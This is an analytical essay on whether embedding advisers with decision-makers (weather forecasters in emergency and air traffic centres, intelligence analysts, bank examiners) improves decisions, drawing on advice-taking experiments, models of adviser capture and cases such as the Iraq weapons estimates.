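Hosterman and colleagues credit formal decision support with giving managers accurate information, but accuracy depends on the forecast, not on where the person explaining it sits. The cover of the National Weather Service's *The Historic Nor'easter of January 2016* (2016) has a photograph of a forecaster from the local office briefing the city's emergency management staff, which doesn't show that the forecaster was stationed with them. New York may well have handled the later storm better, but with two storms and so many changes between them, nobody can work out how much of any improvement came from decision support, let alone from a forecaster's presence.

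In *Estimating the Value of National Weather Service Impact-Based Decision Support Services*, the consultancy ERG tried to get round this problem with a simulation of how decision support affects driving in winter storms. According to ERG, the difficulty is that the weather service only supplies information, and any benefit depends on what officials and then drivers do with it. ERG modelled each stage, from the information to officials' decisions to the public's response, using mathematical relationships from published research. It then ran the model many times with different storms and population sizes, and estimated the value of decision support in each case.

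This is a reasonable way to estimate what decision support is worth if it works as the research suggests, but it cannot test whether the support works. For example, if the model assumes that support raises the share of officials who close dangerous roads from 50% to 60%, that assumption guarantees fewer crashes in the simulation. The New York comparison uses real outcomes but cannot separate the effect of support from other causes.

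### Forecasters beside air traffic controllers

Air traffic centres provide the longest-running example of permanent placement. In April 1977, Southern Airways flight 242 lost both engines in a thunderstorm and crashed, killing 62 of the 85 people on board. Investigators found that one contributing factor was the air traffic system's inability to get current information about dangerous weather to the crew in time. GAO's *Aviation Meteorologists* (2025) recounts that this led the weather service to put forecasters in the centres that control high-altitude flights. Forecasters cover each of the 21 centres for 16 hours a day.

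After three decades of this, nobody knew how good the advice was. When GAO examined the units in 2010, the weather service was fully tracking only three of seven performance measures: whether units contributed to a national thunderstorm forecast, whether they kept their hours and whether their customers were satisfied. It did not track the accuracy of the forecasts behind traffic decisions, because it had no tool for doing so. The satisfaction scores were not much use either, because the agency had combined positive and negative findings into one rating at some sites and then changed its method the following year.

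The same review describes the only trial that comes close to comparing on-site forecasters with remote ones. In August 2006, the weather service had forecasters do the units' work from the nearest forecast office. It found that this was possible and effective, but would be hard to introduce because it required better technology, reliable communications and a change of culture. The finding counts against the second premise, and is more persuasive for coming from the agency that employs the forecasters. However, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the centres and pays for the units, had already asked for a cheaper arrangement. GAO gives no figures from the trial on how controllers' decisions changed.

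Staff shortages later led to more remote working, and forecasters in one centre sometimes had to cover another. A 2016 agreement provided for 90 forecasters across the centres and the national command centre, but by June 2025 there were 69. GAO contacted nine airlines and four associations about this, and seven of the 13 raised concerns. One large airline had noticed less detailed advice from remote forecasters. Four smaller airlines and a pilots' association had seen no direct problem, and the FAA said it had no safety concerns. The big airlines' complaints deserve more weight than the views of the FAA, which has a budget to protect, or the meteorologists' association, which has members' jobs to protect, because the airlines have less to gain from the posts themselves.

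The most detailed complaints came from the associations of meteorologists and controllers, and most were about problems other than distance. Both said that remote forecasters could not see the output of a warning system configured for the other centre. The meteorologists' association said this would hide the system's alerts about gusts and wind shifts, and added that remote forecasters might not know, for example, that the military reserves much of Florida's airspace. But a better data connection would fix the first problem, and a forecaster who covered Florida from elsewhere for a few years would learn about the airspace. A remote forecaster still could not sit down beside a controller who is guiding an aircraft out of a storm. That may matter a great deal for decisions that take seconds, but it matters less for a mayor who has until the evening to order an evacuation.

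One large airline also worried that traffic managers with only a general forecast would overreact or underreact. The controllers' association expected them to be more cautious and cause more delays. If so, embedded forecasters are useful partly because they tell the host when it doesn't need to act, which a count of heeded warnings would miss. In June 2025, the shortage left five of the 21 units with only one or two forecasters, while eight had their full four. To test this idea, researchers could compare how many flights each centre held back in similar weather and how often the storm then failed to arrive. They would have to allow for differences in traffic and for the chance that the agency sent its scarce staff where the weather was worst.

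Opinions from emergency managers are just as hard to interpret, because the support they valued doesn't require a forecaster to be stationed in their building. Malingowski and colleagues report that managers preferred direct contact with forecasters after 2011 but largely got it through an instant messaging system. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found conference calls and briefings the most useful form of support.

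Managers also differ in how well they use forecasts. NOAA describes a research project to identify the personal and job characteristics that make emergency managers better at using them. These differences could bias any comparison of offices with and without a liaison, because a manager who asks for an embedded forecaster might have used forecasts well anyway.

### The plan for the states

Ken Graham, who became director of the National Weather Service in 2022, wanted to offer an embedded forecaster to every state that asked for one. Harvey reports that he hoped to make posts possible in at least 69 places: 50 state emergency centres, ten FEMA regional headquarters and nine Coast Guard district stations. The first forecaster started full-time in Virginia's state centre in November 2024. By January, Graham was calling the results an "absolute game changer", but the forecaster had been there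 only about two months and his own agency had supplied the forecaster.

The agency had intended 2025 to be a test year. On 20 January, the new Trump administration froze federal hiring, and around 600 people left the weather service over the following months through layoffs and early retirement. A post in Texas stayed empty even though the agency had already chosen someone for it. In Minnesota, St. Louis County found a cheaper arrangement with the Duluth forecast office, which agreed in April to send a rotating member of staff to the county's emergency centre five days a week. Rotation shares the work among staff, although Tushman's research suggests that they would also form ties inside the host organisation more slowly.

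The plan has since restarted. Ingold (2026) reports in *Kentucky Emergency Management Operations Center will now be staffed* that the weather service is placing meteorologists in every state's emergency centre and that Kentucky is among the first to get one. Its forecaster, Jon Wilson, had worked for the agency for more than five years but came from Salt Lake City, so he may have to learn Kentucky's weather as well as its government.

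Staffing remains difficult. *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the agency was still reorganising and filling hundreds of vacancies. *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (CBS News, 2026) adds that most of the new jobs are entry-level, and that NOAA had nearly 300 fewer meteorologists and hydrologists at the end of May than in January 2025. An embedded forecaster needs enough experience to work without colleagues nearby, and each one sent to a state leaves one fewer in the offices that produce the warnings. If those warnings get worse, a host may be worse off even if it understands them perfectly.

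In a gradual rollout, the weather service could choose at random which of the willing states got a forecaster first, then compare their decisions with those of the states still waiting. Every state in the comparison would have asked for a forecaster, so the managers' keenness to have one would no longer distort the result.

### The Texas floods of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, floods in central Texas killed at least 135 people, most of them in Kerr County. Two nearby forecast offices were missing some of their senior meteorologists, including liaison staff who would have dealt with county officials from those offices. A separate post for a forecaster embedded in the Texas Division of Emergency Management was also empty.

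The local vacancies may have mattered because of what people in these posts do before a flood. US law makes each forecast office's warning coordination meteorologist responsible for working with state and local agencies to plan an effective response. Harvey cites reports that Kerr County's leaders missed meetings with state emergency officials in the days before the flood, slept through its start and took hours to send alerts through the county's system. A good coordinator might have noticed the missed meetings and arranged for someone to answer the telephone at night.

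However, Harvey had found no evidence by September 2025 that the vacancies contributed to the deaths. The failures she describes were mainly the county's, and a coordinator cannot make officials attend a meeting or stay awake. The evidence so far supports the view that the vacancies did not contribute, though finding no link two months after a disaster is not strong proof.

The embedded post probably made less difference. The state agency said that it already had its own meteorologists and coordinated regularly with the weather service, so the new forecaster would have joined people who could read the same forecasts. A clearer warning in the state's office would still have had to reach county leaders, who were asleep. A single full-time forecaster works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and this flood began in the early hours of a public holiday. The air traffic units have four forecasters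 each to cover more hours, but they still close at night.

Records could help answer the local question. They would show whether anyone at the forecast offices tried to reach a county official that night, which number they called, and whether the missing staff were the ones who knew a better number.

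## Whether decision-makers give more weight to advisers they know

A mayor who understands a flood forecast may still think the forecaster is exaggerating. The third premise is that months of working together make this suspicion less likely, and that the extra trust goes mainly to good advice. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people respond to advice, most of which share one simple design.

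### How far people move

A participant makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, for example, participants judged the age of 24 faces in one round and their trustworthiness in another. After each judgement, a line of text gave them a second figure without saying where it came from, and they could revise their own. From these figures, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

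weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a face is 40 years old, is then advised that it is 50, and settles on 43, they have given the advice a weight of 0.3.

Suppose a mayor estimates a 1% chance of a flood tonight, a hydrologist says 10%, and the threshold for closing the flood barrier is 5%. If the mayor gives the hydrologist's estimate a weight of 0.39, the revised estimate is 1 + 0.39 × 9, or about 4.5%, and the barrier stays open. At a weight of 0.5, the revised estimate is 5.5%, and the mayor closes the barrier. The estimate reaches the threshold at a weight of four ninths, or about 0.44.

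*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 samples with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of advice of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42. The weight varied with what the experimenters told participants about the adviser.

| What participants heard about the adviser | Average weight | Mayor's revised estimate | Barrier |
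|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to give poor advice | 0.32 | 3.9% | Open |
| Nothing either way | 0.37 | 4.3% | Open |
| Likely to give good advice | 0.48 | 5.3% | Closed |

Introducing the hydrologist as an expert could therefore change the mayor's decision, even if the two are strangers, but the margin is small. When Bailey and colleagues adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished, the average for well-regarded advisers fell to 0.41. With that average, the mayor would reach only 4.7% and leave the barrier open. A second test found no significant sign of missing studies in that group, so the adjustment may be too large.

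Even 0.48 is a low weight for an expert's advice. Equal weighting is best when both people are equally accurate, but *Context of advice* points out that it undervalues a more accurate adviser. If the two people's errors are independent and neither person consistently estimates too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is *m*² ÷ (*m*² + *a*²), where *m* is the typical size of the mayor's error and *a* that of the adviser's. A mayor whose errors are usually twice as large as the hydrologist's should give the advice a weight of 0.8, which makes the revised estimate 8.2%.

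An average can also hide differences in how people respond to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies and sorted them by whether people ignored the advice, adopted it outright or compromised. Compromise was the most common choice overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies more people ignored the advice than compromised.

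This matters a lot when a decision has a threshold. Suppose 100 mayors give the hydrologist's advice an average weight of 0.39, and each needs a weight of 0.44 to close the barrier. If all of them give it 0.39, none closes the barrier. If 61 ignore the advice and 39 adopt it in full, 39 close the barrier. If 30 ignore it, ten adopt it in full and the other 60 give it a weight of about 0.48, then 70 close the barrier. A liaison who raised the average slightly might therefore change many decisions or none, depending on how many mayors were just below 0.44.

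The formula is also hard to interpret when probabilities are small. It puts the halfway point between 1% and 10% at 5.5%, but someone who thinks in ratios would put it at about 3.2%, which is roughly three times the lower figure and a third of the higher one. A mayor who thinks this way could believe they had met the hydrologist halfway and still leave the barrier open. In many of the pooled experiments, participants estimated things like distances, coins in a jar or calories, so the results are weak evidence of how officials compromise over rare disasters.

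### Reasons and reputations

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that participants discounted advice relative to their own opinions. They attribute this to people knowing why they hold their own view but not why the adviser disagrees. Three of their studies measured how much weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much people would pay for it.

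If people discount advice because they know their own reasons better than the adviser's, a liaison who works nearby has an obvious advantage and can explain in person which gauge is rising and why it matters. But this is probably not the whole explanation. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur* notes that people also discount advice about unfamiliar situations, where they have hardly more evidence for their own view than for the adviser's. A decision-maker may therefore still resist a warning after a liaison has explained all the reasons for it.

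Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form opinions of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This is a serious problem for anyone who warns of unlikely harms. Suppose a liaison gives a mayor five sound warnings over a year, each of a 10% chance of flooding. There is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that no flood follows any of them, in which case the mayor will have seen five apparent false alarms. Elazar may have lost credibility in this way after the false alarm of May 1973.

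Weather forecasters can offset the damage, because they also make everyday forecasts that the host can check. A mayor who has seen rain on about seven in ten of the days when the liaison forecast a 70% chance of it has some reason to believe the liaison's flood warnings. Specialists in rarer harms, such as reactor accidents, have fewer chances to build a record.

A good reputation might also make an adviser more hesitant to recommend action. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) modelled an expert who advises a series of people and cares about being trusted in future. In the model, if a failure reveals at least as much about the expert's ability as a success, a more respected expert needs evidence at least as strong as a less respected expert would need before recommending action, and often stronger. This is a mathematical result that nobody has tested on liaisons, but it suggests that liaisons could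 become slower to recommend action after years of earning trust.

### Advisers people already know

The closest experimental test of the premise involved auditors, who check companies' accounts and often ask colleagues for informal advice. *How Do Auditors Weight Informal Contrary Advice* (Kadous, Leiby and Peecher, 2013) compared advice from colleagues with whom an auditor had a stronger or weaker social bond. Auditors who did not specialise in the task gave heavy weight to advice from closer colleagues whether or not it was well justified, but judged advice from less close colleagues by how well the adviser could justify it.

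This supports half of the premise and undermines the other half. Most mayors are not hydrologists, so working beside one would probably make them more willing to listen. Suppose, however, that the hydrologist misreads a gauge and puts the chance of a flood at 10% when the evidence supports only 3%. A mayor whose own estimate is 1% and who gives the advice a weight of 0.39 arrives at about 4.5% and correctly leaves the barrier open. If the mayor trusts the hydrologist enough to use a weight of 0.6, the estimate rises to 6.4% and the mayor closes the barrier unnecessarily.

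Specialists, by contrast, discounted well-justified advice from close colleagues, even though they rated its quality as fairly high. Kadous and colleagues suspect that specialists feel uncomfortable when a friend has a better answer in their own field, but say that this needs further research. Goizueta Business School's *The challenge of accurately weighting contrary advice* adds that both groups' errors made the auditors' conclusions harder to defend. A liaison might therefore have more success with a mayor than with the host's own engineers, whose resistance could cancel the benefit if they also advise the mayor.

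Gies Business (2026) describes related research on auditors who consider AI one of their weaker skills. The researchers theorize that these auditors feel inadequate when their firm heavily emphasizes AI, and protect themselves by discounting good AI-based advice. If officials react to specialists in the same way, liaisons who make the host's staff feel ignorant will lose influence even when their advice is good.

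People also judge advisers by signs that have little to do with accuracy. Gold, Kadous and Leiby (2024), in *Does Status Equal Substance*, found that auditors mistook a specialist's social status for competence unless something prompted them to consider the two separately. This would put a junior forecaster on loan at a disadvantage, although the host could easily add such a prompt to its procedures. According to *Trust is a two-way street*, people who lack direct evidence of accuracy must rely on other signals, such as expertise and past performance, but a newly arrived liaison has no record with the host. People also tend to prefer confident advice, and a forecast of "10%" can sound like doubt even when the forecaster is sure the figure is right.

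Over months of contact, a host should in principle come to rely on experience instead of these signs, but only if the host finds out who was right. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2021) examines how people come to trust advisers with and without such feedback. When people's errors were correlated, trust developed in predictably different ways in the two conditions. An official who never learns the outcome will probably judge the liaison by how often they agree. A liaison who has absorbed the office's mistaken assumptions would then seem more reliable than one who has not.

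In general, there is little evidence that people recognise accurate advice. Bailey and colleagues conclude that an adviser's perceived quality predicted how much weight people gave the advice, but that its actual accuracy had no independent predictive value. However, they left actual accuracy out of their main analysis because they could classify only 35% of the results by it. Their data therefore do not show that people are unable to tell good advice from bad.

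### The appeal of outsiders

Familiarity may reduce an adviser's influence. *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) describes two companies whose managers seemed to prefer knowledge from outside. One of them, the American salad buffet chain Fresh Choice, borrowed dishes, restaurant design and staff training from a smaller competitor called Zoopa. After Fresh Choice bought Zoopa in 1997, Fresh Choice executives criticised the Zoopa managers they had recently admired and showed less interest in their methods. The three Zoopa general managers who had joined Fresh Choice left within three months.

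Xerox showed more interest in an online document service when it came from outsiders than from its own researchers. Executives were reluctant to support the version from the company's research centre, and by 1999 its funding had stopped. But when an outside firm, Impresse, developed something similar, Xerox sent two managers to study the firm as a possible partner or acquisition.

Menon and Pfeffer offer three explanations for why managers may value outsiders' ideas more than colleagues' ideas. The first is that colleagues compete for promotion, so praising a colleague's idea helps a rival, while learning from another company earns credit. They asked 110 business students to award bonuses to two imaginary hotel managers with similar results. The manager who had copied a competitor received $57 on average, and the one who had copied another hotel in the same chain received $42. The second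 is that outsiders' knowledge is harder to obtain, and people value what is scarce. The third is that insiders' flaws are easier to see. Fresh Choice's managers noticed how much food Zoopa wasted only after they owned it. A Xerox executive who compared familiar researchers with Impresse's staff said that "you choose the people you know less about".

Both companies may have been responding to new information. Wasted food is a good reason to think less of a restaurant's managers, and Impresse's progress was evidence that customers might want the service. The research centre's chief scientist admitted that it had not been clear three years earlier that the idea was right. Menon and Pfeffer call their research exploratory, and it concerns business ideas rather than warnings.

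Rivalry has the best experimental support of the three explanations. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) found that people expected to lose more status by using knowledge from an internal rival than from an external one, and so valued the internal rival's knowledge less. The effect weakened when participants first had a chance to affirm their own worth.

Rivalry should also matter least for a liaison, because someone paid and promoted by the weather service is not competing with the host's managers for their jobs. Those managers may therefore be more willing to accept a warning from a liaison than the same warning from an in-house expert. The host's own meteorologists may still see the liaison as a threat to their position, and rivalry would matter more if the liaison began hoping for a permanent job there.

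Scarcity does apply to liaisons, since a forecaster who is available every morning attracts less attention than one who flies in for a crisis. If the sending body pays, the host also has no expense to justify by listening. Visible flaws apply even more strongly, because the host will see the liaison's abandoned forecasts, doubts and bad days. But the host will also see the liaison's reasoning, which Yaniv and Kleinberger think people usually can't see when they take advice. An official who watches a forecast change three times in a day may decide that the forecaster is guessing, or may learn that good forecasts change as new data arrive. A liaison can encourage the second conclusion by explaining each change as it happens.

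None of this evidence isolates the effect of sharing an office. Xerox's researchers worked in California, while the executives who made funding decisions were in Rochester, New York. The researchers were insiders because they worked for the same company as the executives, but a liaison usually has a different employer from the decision-makers.

### From the laboratory to the emergency office

Experiments can establish causes more readily than studies of real disasters can. If researchers present the same advice under two descriptions and randomly assign participants to them, any consistent difference in the weight participants give the advice must come from the description. Few experiments, however, have involved a working relationship. Of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues pooled, 111 received the advice by computer, and most of the studies kept adviser and participant anonymous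 to each other. Only two samples met their advisers face to face. They gave the advice average weights of 0.43 and 0.65, but both consisted of students in China making career decisions, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect of meeting in person.

Discounting advice may also be more sensible in real decisions than in laboratory experiments. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where trusting too easily can have very bad consequences. A participant guessing ages has no reason to suspect the adviser's motives, but EU governments' suspicions of national bias in warnings about Georgia were sometimes justified.

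Weather services could run a more realistic test. Before a briefing, emergency managers would write down their own estimate of the chance of a flood or storm. The service would then randomly assign either a forecaster they knew or one they didn't to telephone them with the official figure, and the managers would revise their estimates. Over enough briefings, researchers could see whether managers gave more weight to forecasters they knew, and whether the extra weight went to the forecasts that proved more accurate.

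Measuring how much weight decision-makers give to advice would show what they believe, but not whether they act on it. A mayor may accept a hydrologist's estimate of a 10% chance of flooding and still leave the barrier open because the port's owners would object to closing it. Another may privately think the chance is 2% and close it anyway, to avoid having to explain to an inquiry why a warning was ignored. Committees also make many of these decisions, and Bailey and colleagues excluded results from groups and pairs.

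## Whether an embedded adviser keeps giving unwelcome warnings

The fourth premise is that the liaison keeps giving the host unwelcome warnings. If the liaison stops, the host may go unwarned even if it trusts the liaison completely. The danger is capture, in which the liaison comes to share the host's interests. Capture doesn't require a bribe, and the liaison may not notice it.

### Why a liaison might hold back

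A forecaster who hopes for a permanent job in the emergency office, or whose annual review relies on the mayor's opinion, has a reason not to annoy the mayor. Friendship can have the same effect, because it is hard to tell a friend to cancel a festival he has spent a year planning. Months of shared work also change what seems normal, so if everyone in the office remembers the last evacuation as a fiasco, the forecaster may come to see a needless evacuation as the worst possible outcome. Liaisons also cannot warn officials who stop inviting them to meetings, so they may be tempted to withhold a doubtful warning to make sure officials will still listen to a more serious one.

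The economist Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) uses a model to show that workers have an incentive to agree with their supervisors when firms judge performance subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss hires an employee to estimate a number, and the harder the employee works, the more accurate the estimate becomes. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own figure.

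An employee who doesn't know what the boss thinks does best by reporting honestly, because the boss's estimate is probably near the truth. But working in the same office gives the employee hints about the boss's view, and the employee then does better by shading the report towards it. Suppose a hydrologist puts the chance of a flood at 10% and has heard the mayor put it at about 2% over lunch. If the mayor gives advice a weight of 0.39, an honest report of 10% raises the mayor's estimate to 5.1%, just enough to justify closing the flood barrier. If the hydrologist reports 6% instead, the mayor's estimate rises only to 3.6%, and the barrier stays open.

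Prendergast concludes that firms may be better off without incentive pay, because it would discourage honest opinions. The argument applies more to rare disasters than to everyday weather, because the host soon sees who was right about the weather, but it may take years for anyone to see who was right about a disaster.

A liaison may also distort advice while sincerely trying to protect the host. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and wants what the decision-maker wants, except that the adviser ignores the value of rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, the adviser leans towards projects the decision-maker is more likely to accept, even when another would be better for both. A liaison who thinks a hospital should move its patients might recommend sandbags instead, because the director is more likely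 to agree to them.

*Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes how JP Morgan Private Bank placed risk managers beside the people whose investments they assessed. One of these risk managers, Gregoriy Zhikarev, said a portfolio manager might propose three trades that all added to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten, he said, the manager had not intended this, and the two of them would redesign the trades together. This is a good argument for embedding, because a single deal can change a bank's risks and a distant committee would learn of it too late.

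Kaplan and Mikes warn that embedded risk managers may "go native" by joining the business unit's inner circle, "becoming deal makers rather than deal questioners". They say the company's senior risk officer, and ultimately its chief executive, is responsible for preventing this. The company cases they use as evidence show that the danger is familiar, but not how common it is.

### What the host learns from silence

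A liaison who withholds warnings does more damage than the missing warnings alone, because the host also draws conclusions from silence. Suppose flooding is possible on 1,000 nights, with a 10% chance on each. An honest liaison warns before 80% of the floods and on 10% of the other nights. A captured liaison is equally skilled but withholds half of all warnings at random.

| Over 1,000 nights | Honest liaison | Captured liaison |
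|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a flood | 80 | 40 |
| Warning, but no flood | 90 | 45 |
| Silence, then a flood | 20 | 60 |
| Silence and no flood | 810 | 855 |
| Chance of a flood after a warning | 47% | 47% |
| Chance of a flood after silence | 2.4% | 6.6% |

With the same cost of 1, loss of 20 and threshold of 5%, an operator without a liaison should close the barrier every night, at a total cost of 1,000. With an honest liaison, the operator can leave the barrier open unless warned, which costs 170 for the closures and 400 for the 20 missed floods, or 570 in total. If the operator relies on the captured liaison in the same way, the closures cost 85 and the 60 missed floods cost 1,200, for a total of 1,285, which is worse than having no liaison.

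In this example, the liaison does more harm than good once they withhold more than about 30% of warnings. An operator who knew that half were missing would go back to closing the barrier every night, because a night without a warning would still carry a 6.6% chance of a flood. The liaison would then have no effect on the operator's decisions.

The operator is unlikely to discover that a liaison has been captured by checking the liaison's record. Warnings from the captured liaison and the honest one both come true 47% of the time, so the two look equally accurate. The difference shows only in how often floods follow silence. If the liaison is silent on ten risky nights a year, the operator would see about one unannounced flood every four years with the honest liaison and one every year and a half with the captured one. An operator might notice this after a decade or so, but the operator of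 a nuclear reactor never would, because accidents are too rare.

Real liaisons would be selective about which warnings they withhold. One who withheld only the weakest would do less harm than one who withheld warnings at random, and might even help a host that was acting too often. But the hardest warnings to give are those that call for expensive action, and hosts usually consider such action only when the possible loss is large.

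### The argument over distance in American intelligence

Intelligence officers have debated how close an adviser should be to decision-makers since the 1940s. Jack Davis traces the argument in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* to Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who worked in wartime intelligence research. After the war, the State Department took over Kent's research unit and spread the staff across the department's regional policy offices, where they worked directly for the officials in charge. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, which Davis considers probably the most influential book on American intelligence analysis.

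Kent feared that policy officials would use analysts as assistants, occupy them with trivial questions and let research standards slip. He thought that good management could partly fix this, but that nothing could stop analysts who worked for policy officials from fitting their conclusions to those officials' wishes. His rule was that intelligence should be close enough to policy to get guidance but "not be so close that it loses its objectivity and integrity of judgement". He admitted that too much distance was the greater danger, but still recommended keeping analysts in a separate organisation and making every effort to keep them in contact with policy officials.

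Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a research branch at the CIA's predecessor, attacked this in a review. He objected to treating the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" that analysts read out to planners. He thought analysts should tell elected leaders which causes of an event the United States could influence. For example, they should explain what would decide whether General de Gaulle came to power and how outsiders could affect it, rather than predict the day it would happen. To do this, analysts need to know what leaders might be willing to do, just as Runk had to know the rescuers' plans in Joplin.

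Both men's fears came true at different times. In the early 1960s, the CIA moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia, and its analysts became more inward-looking. Kent now emphasised independence more, and warned that analysts who "go downtown" would "begin to serve power rather than truth". But independence did not make policymakers listen, and President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, increasingly bypassed the agency's judgements. When Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, tried to move analysts closer to policymakers, experienced staff in Davis's training course cited Kent as a reason to refuse.

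Davis favoured combining the two approaches. Analysts already spent a year or two in policy offices, doing normal policy work and learning what the offices needed. He suggested adding postings as short as a day or a week, provided that nobody presented the analyst's policy work as an intelligence assessment. During such a posting, the analyst would be close to the host office but would not be responsible for warning it.

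Stephen Marrin, an intelligence scholar, doubts that concern for objectivity keeps analysts away from policymakers. His 2007 article *At Arm's Length or at the Elbow*, as summarized in *In your own back room?*, attributes the distance to the hierarchical and adversarial way national security decisions are made. In his view, analysts then justify it with a "myth" based on an unrealistic picture of how officials decide. *Synthesizing with Clients*, an article published by the CIA, similarly argues that the fear of contamination came entirely from analysts and that policymakers never shared it. The fear could still be justified, since analysts would feel the pressure and a policymaker who receives agreeable advice has little reason to complain.

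### The estimates of Iraqi weapons

Investigators have examined the American intelligence on Iraqi weapons in unusual detail. The government was considering war and wanted a confident statement that Iraq had dangerous weapons, so doubt was unwelcome. An analyst influenced by the government would have exaggerated the threat rather than played it down.

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, largely because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that might have been suitable for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy said the tubes were more likely to be for rockets. But they still "went along" with the overall conclusion because, as they told the presidential commission that later investigated the intelligence failure, their department did not want to contradict it before the war. Only the State Department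 dissented. Patricia Wald, a retired judge who served on the commission, describes the case in *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006).

The public version of the agencies' document also left out 15 of the original's 40 caveats. Wald argues that the evidence was very thin and that the agencies should have told people so. This is compatible with Betts's view that the estimate was reasonable, because an estimate can be the best available guess and still deserve little confidence.

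Nobody has settled whether political pressure contributed. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes the commission as finding that analysts "universally agreed" pressure had not changed their judgements, but that their environment "did not encourage skepticism". War and Decision, a website that defends the administration's officials, quotes the commission as also finding no politicisation even under a broader definition. Senator Pat Roberts, whose committee ran a separate inquiry, said it had interviewed more than 250 analysts and none had reported any pressure, according to the Washington Examiner's *(Update) "Politicized" Intelligence and the CIA* (2006).

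Paul Pillar, formerly the CIA's senior analyst for the region, thought these inquiries had asked the wrong question. At a meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he argued that pressure of this kind almost never involves direct coercion. Draft reports that suited the administration passed through review more easily than others, and he thought managers wanted to avoid sending policymakers unwelcome conclusions. He conceded that without this influence the main judgements about weapons would have been fundamentally the same, though their wording and caveats would have differed.

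The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* replied that Pillar had described pressure from within the intelligence agencies. That clears policymakers of giving orders, but it is also what one would expect of capture, in which advisers anticipate a reaction and adjust before anyone asks. The commission saw something similar in the president's daily intelligence reports, which it said seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their most important reader interested (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes that the estimates shifted in 2002 in a way that "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers, which is probably as far as the evidence goes.

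On the related question of Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda, the analysts did keep giving the unwelcome answer. According to Pillar, they never concluded that the two had anything close to an alliance. Officials got round this by picking out pieces of raw intelligence to suggest one. The fourth premise, that an embedded adviser keeps giving unwelcome warnings, can therefore hold without improving the decision.

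The episode is a poor test of embedding, because the Energy Department's experts did not work inside the White House. Their case suggests that keeping advisers out of the building does not necessarily stop them from bending to a decision-maker's wishes. Britain offers a closer parallel. John Scarlett, a career intelligence officer, chaired the committee that prepared the government's public dossier on Iraqi weapons, and had ready access to the prime minister. The Independent reported the charge that this closeness had seduced him, and noted that Alastair Campbell, the prime minister's communications chief, called him a "mate". Lord Hutton's inquiry, in a passage reproduced by the Acronym Institute, did not find that the prime minister's wish for a strong dossier had "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and his colleagues, but could not completely rule it out.

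Wald credits her commission's success partly to members whose close ties with senior policymakers allowed them to insist on access and urge quick action. The White House soon announced that it would adopt 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations. But the commission's message was not unwelcome, because, as Wald acknowledges, it suited the administration for people to learn that the intelligence it had received was faulty.

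### Examiners who work inside banks

Bank examiners are a better test of the effects of closeness, because some of them spend years inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to bank examiners. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* drew on interviews with New York Fed staff, some of whom thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. One claimed that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in.

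Beim also found that staff at the Federal Reserve were afraid to contradict their superiors. His report describes two kinds of deference, and interviews held after a crisis cannot show how much each contributed. People who have just been through a failure also have reasons to blame the institution's culture instead of their own judgement.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after seven months. She had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from about 46 hours of conversations that she had secretly recorded. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. If her account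 is right, the pressure to soften an unwelcome finding came from the organisation that sent her, so protecting her from the host organisation would not have solved the problem.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 had a different cause again. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had been slow to recognise how vulnerable the bank was as it grew. But when the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors did not force it to fix them quickly enough, and the review partly attributes this to a policy shift that led staff to gather more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, had inherited that policy from a predecessor, so he had some interest in blaming it. Even so, 31 findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that examiners had become too friendly with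 the bank to criticise it.

### Inspectors who live near nuclear plants

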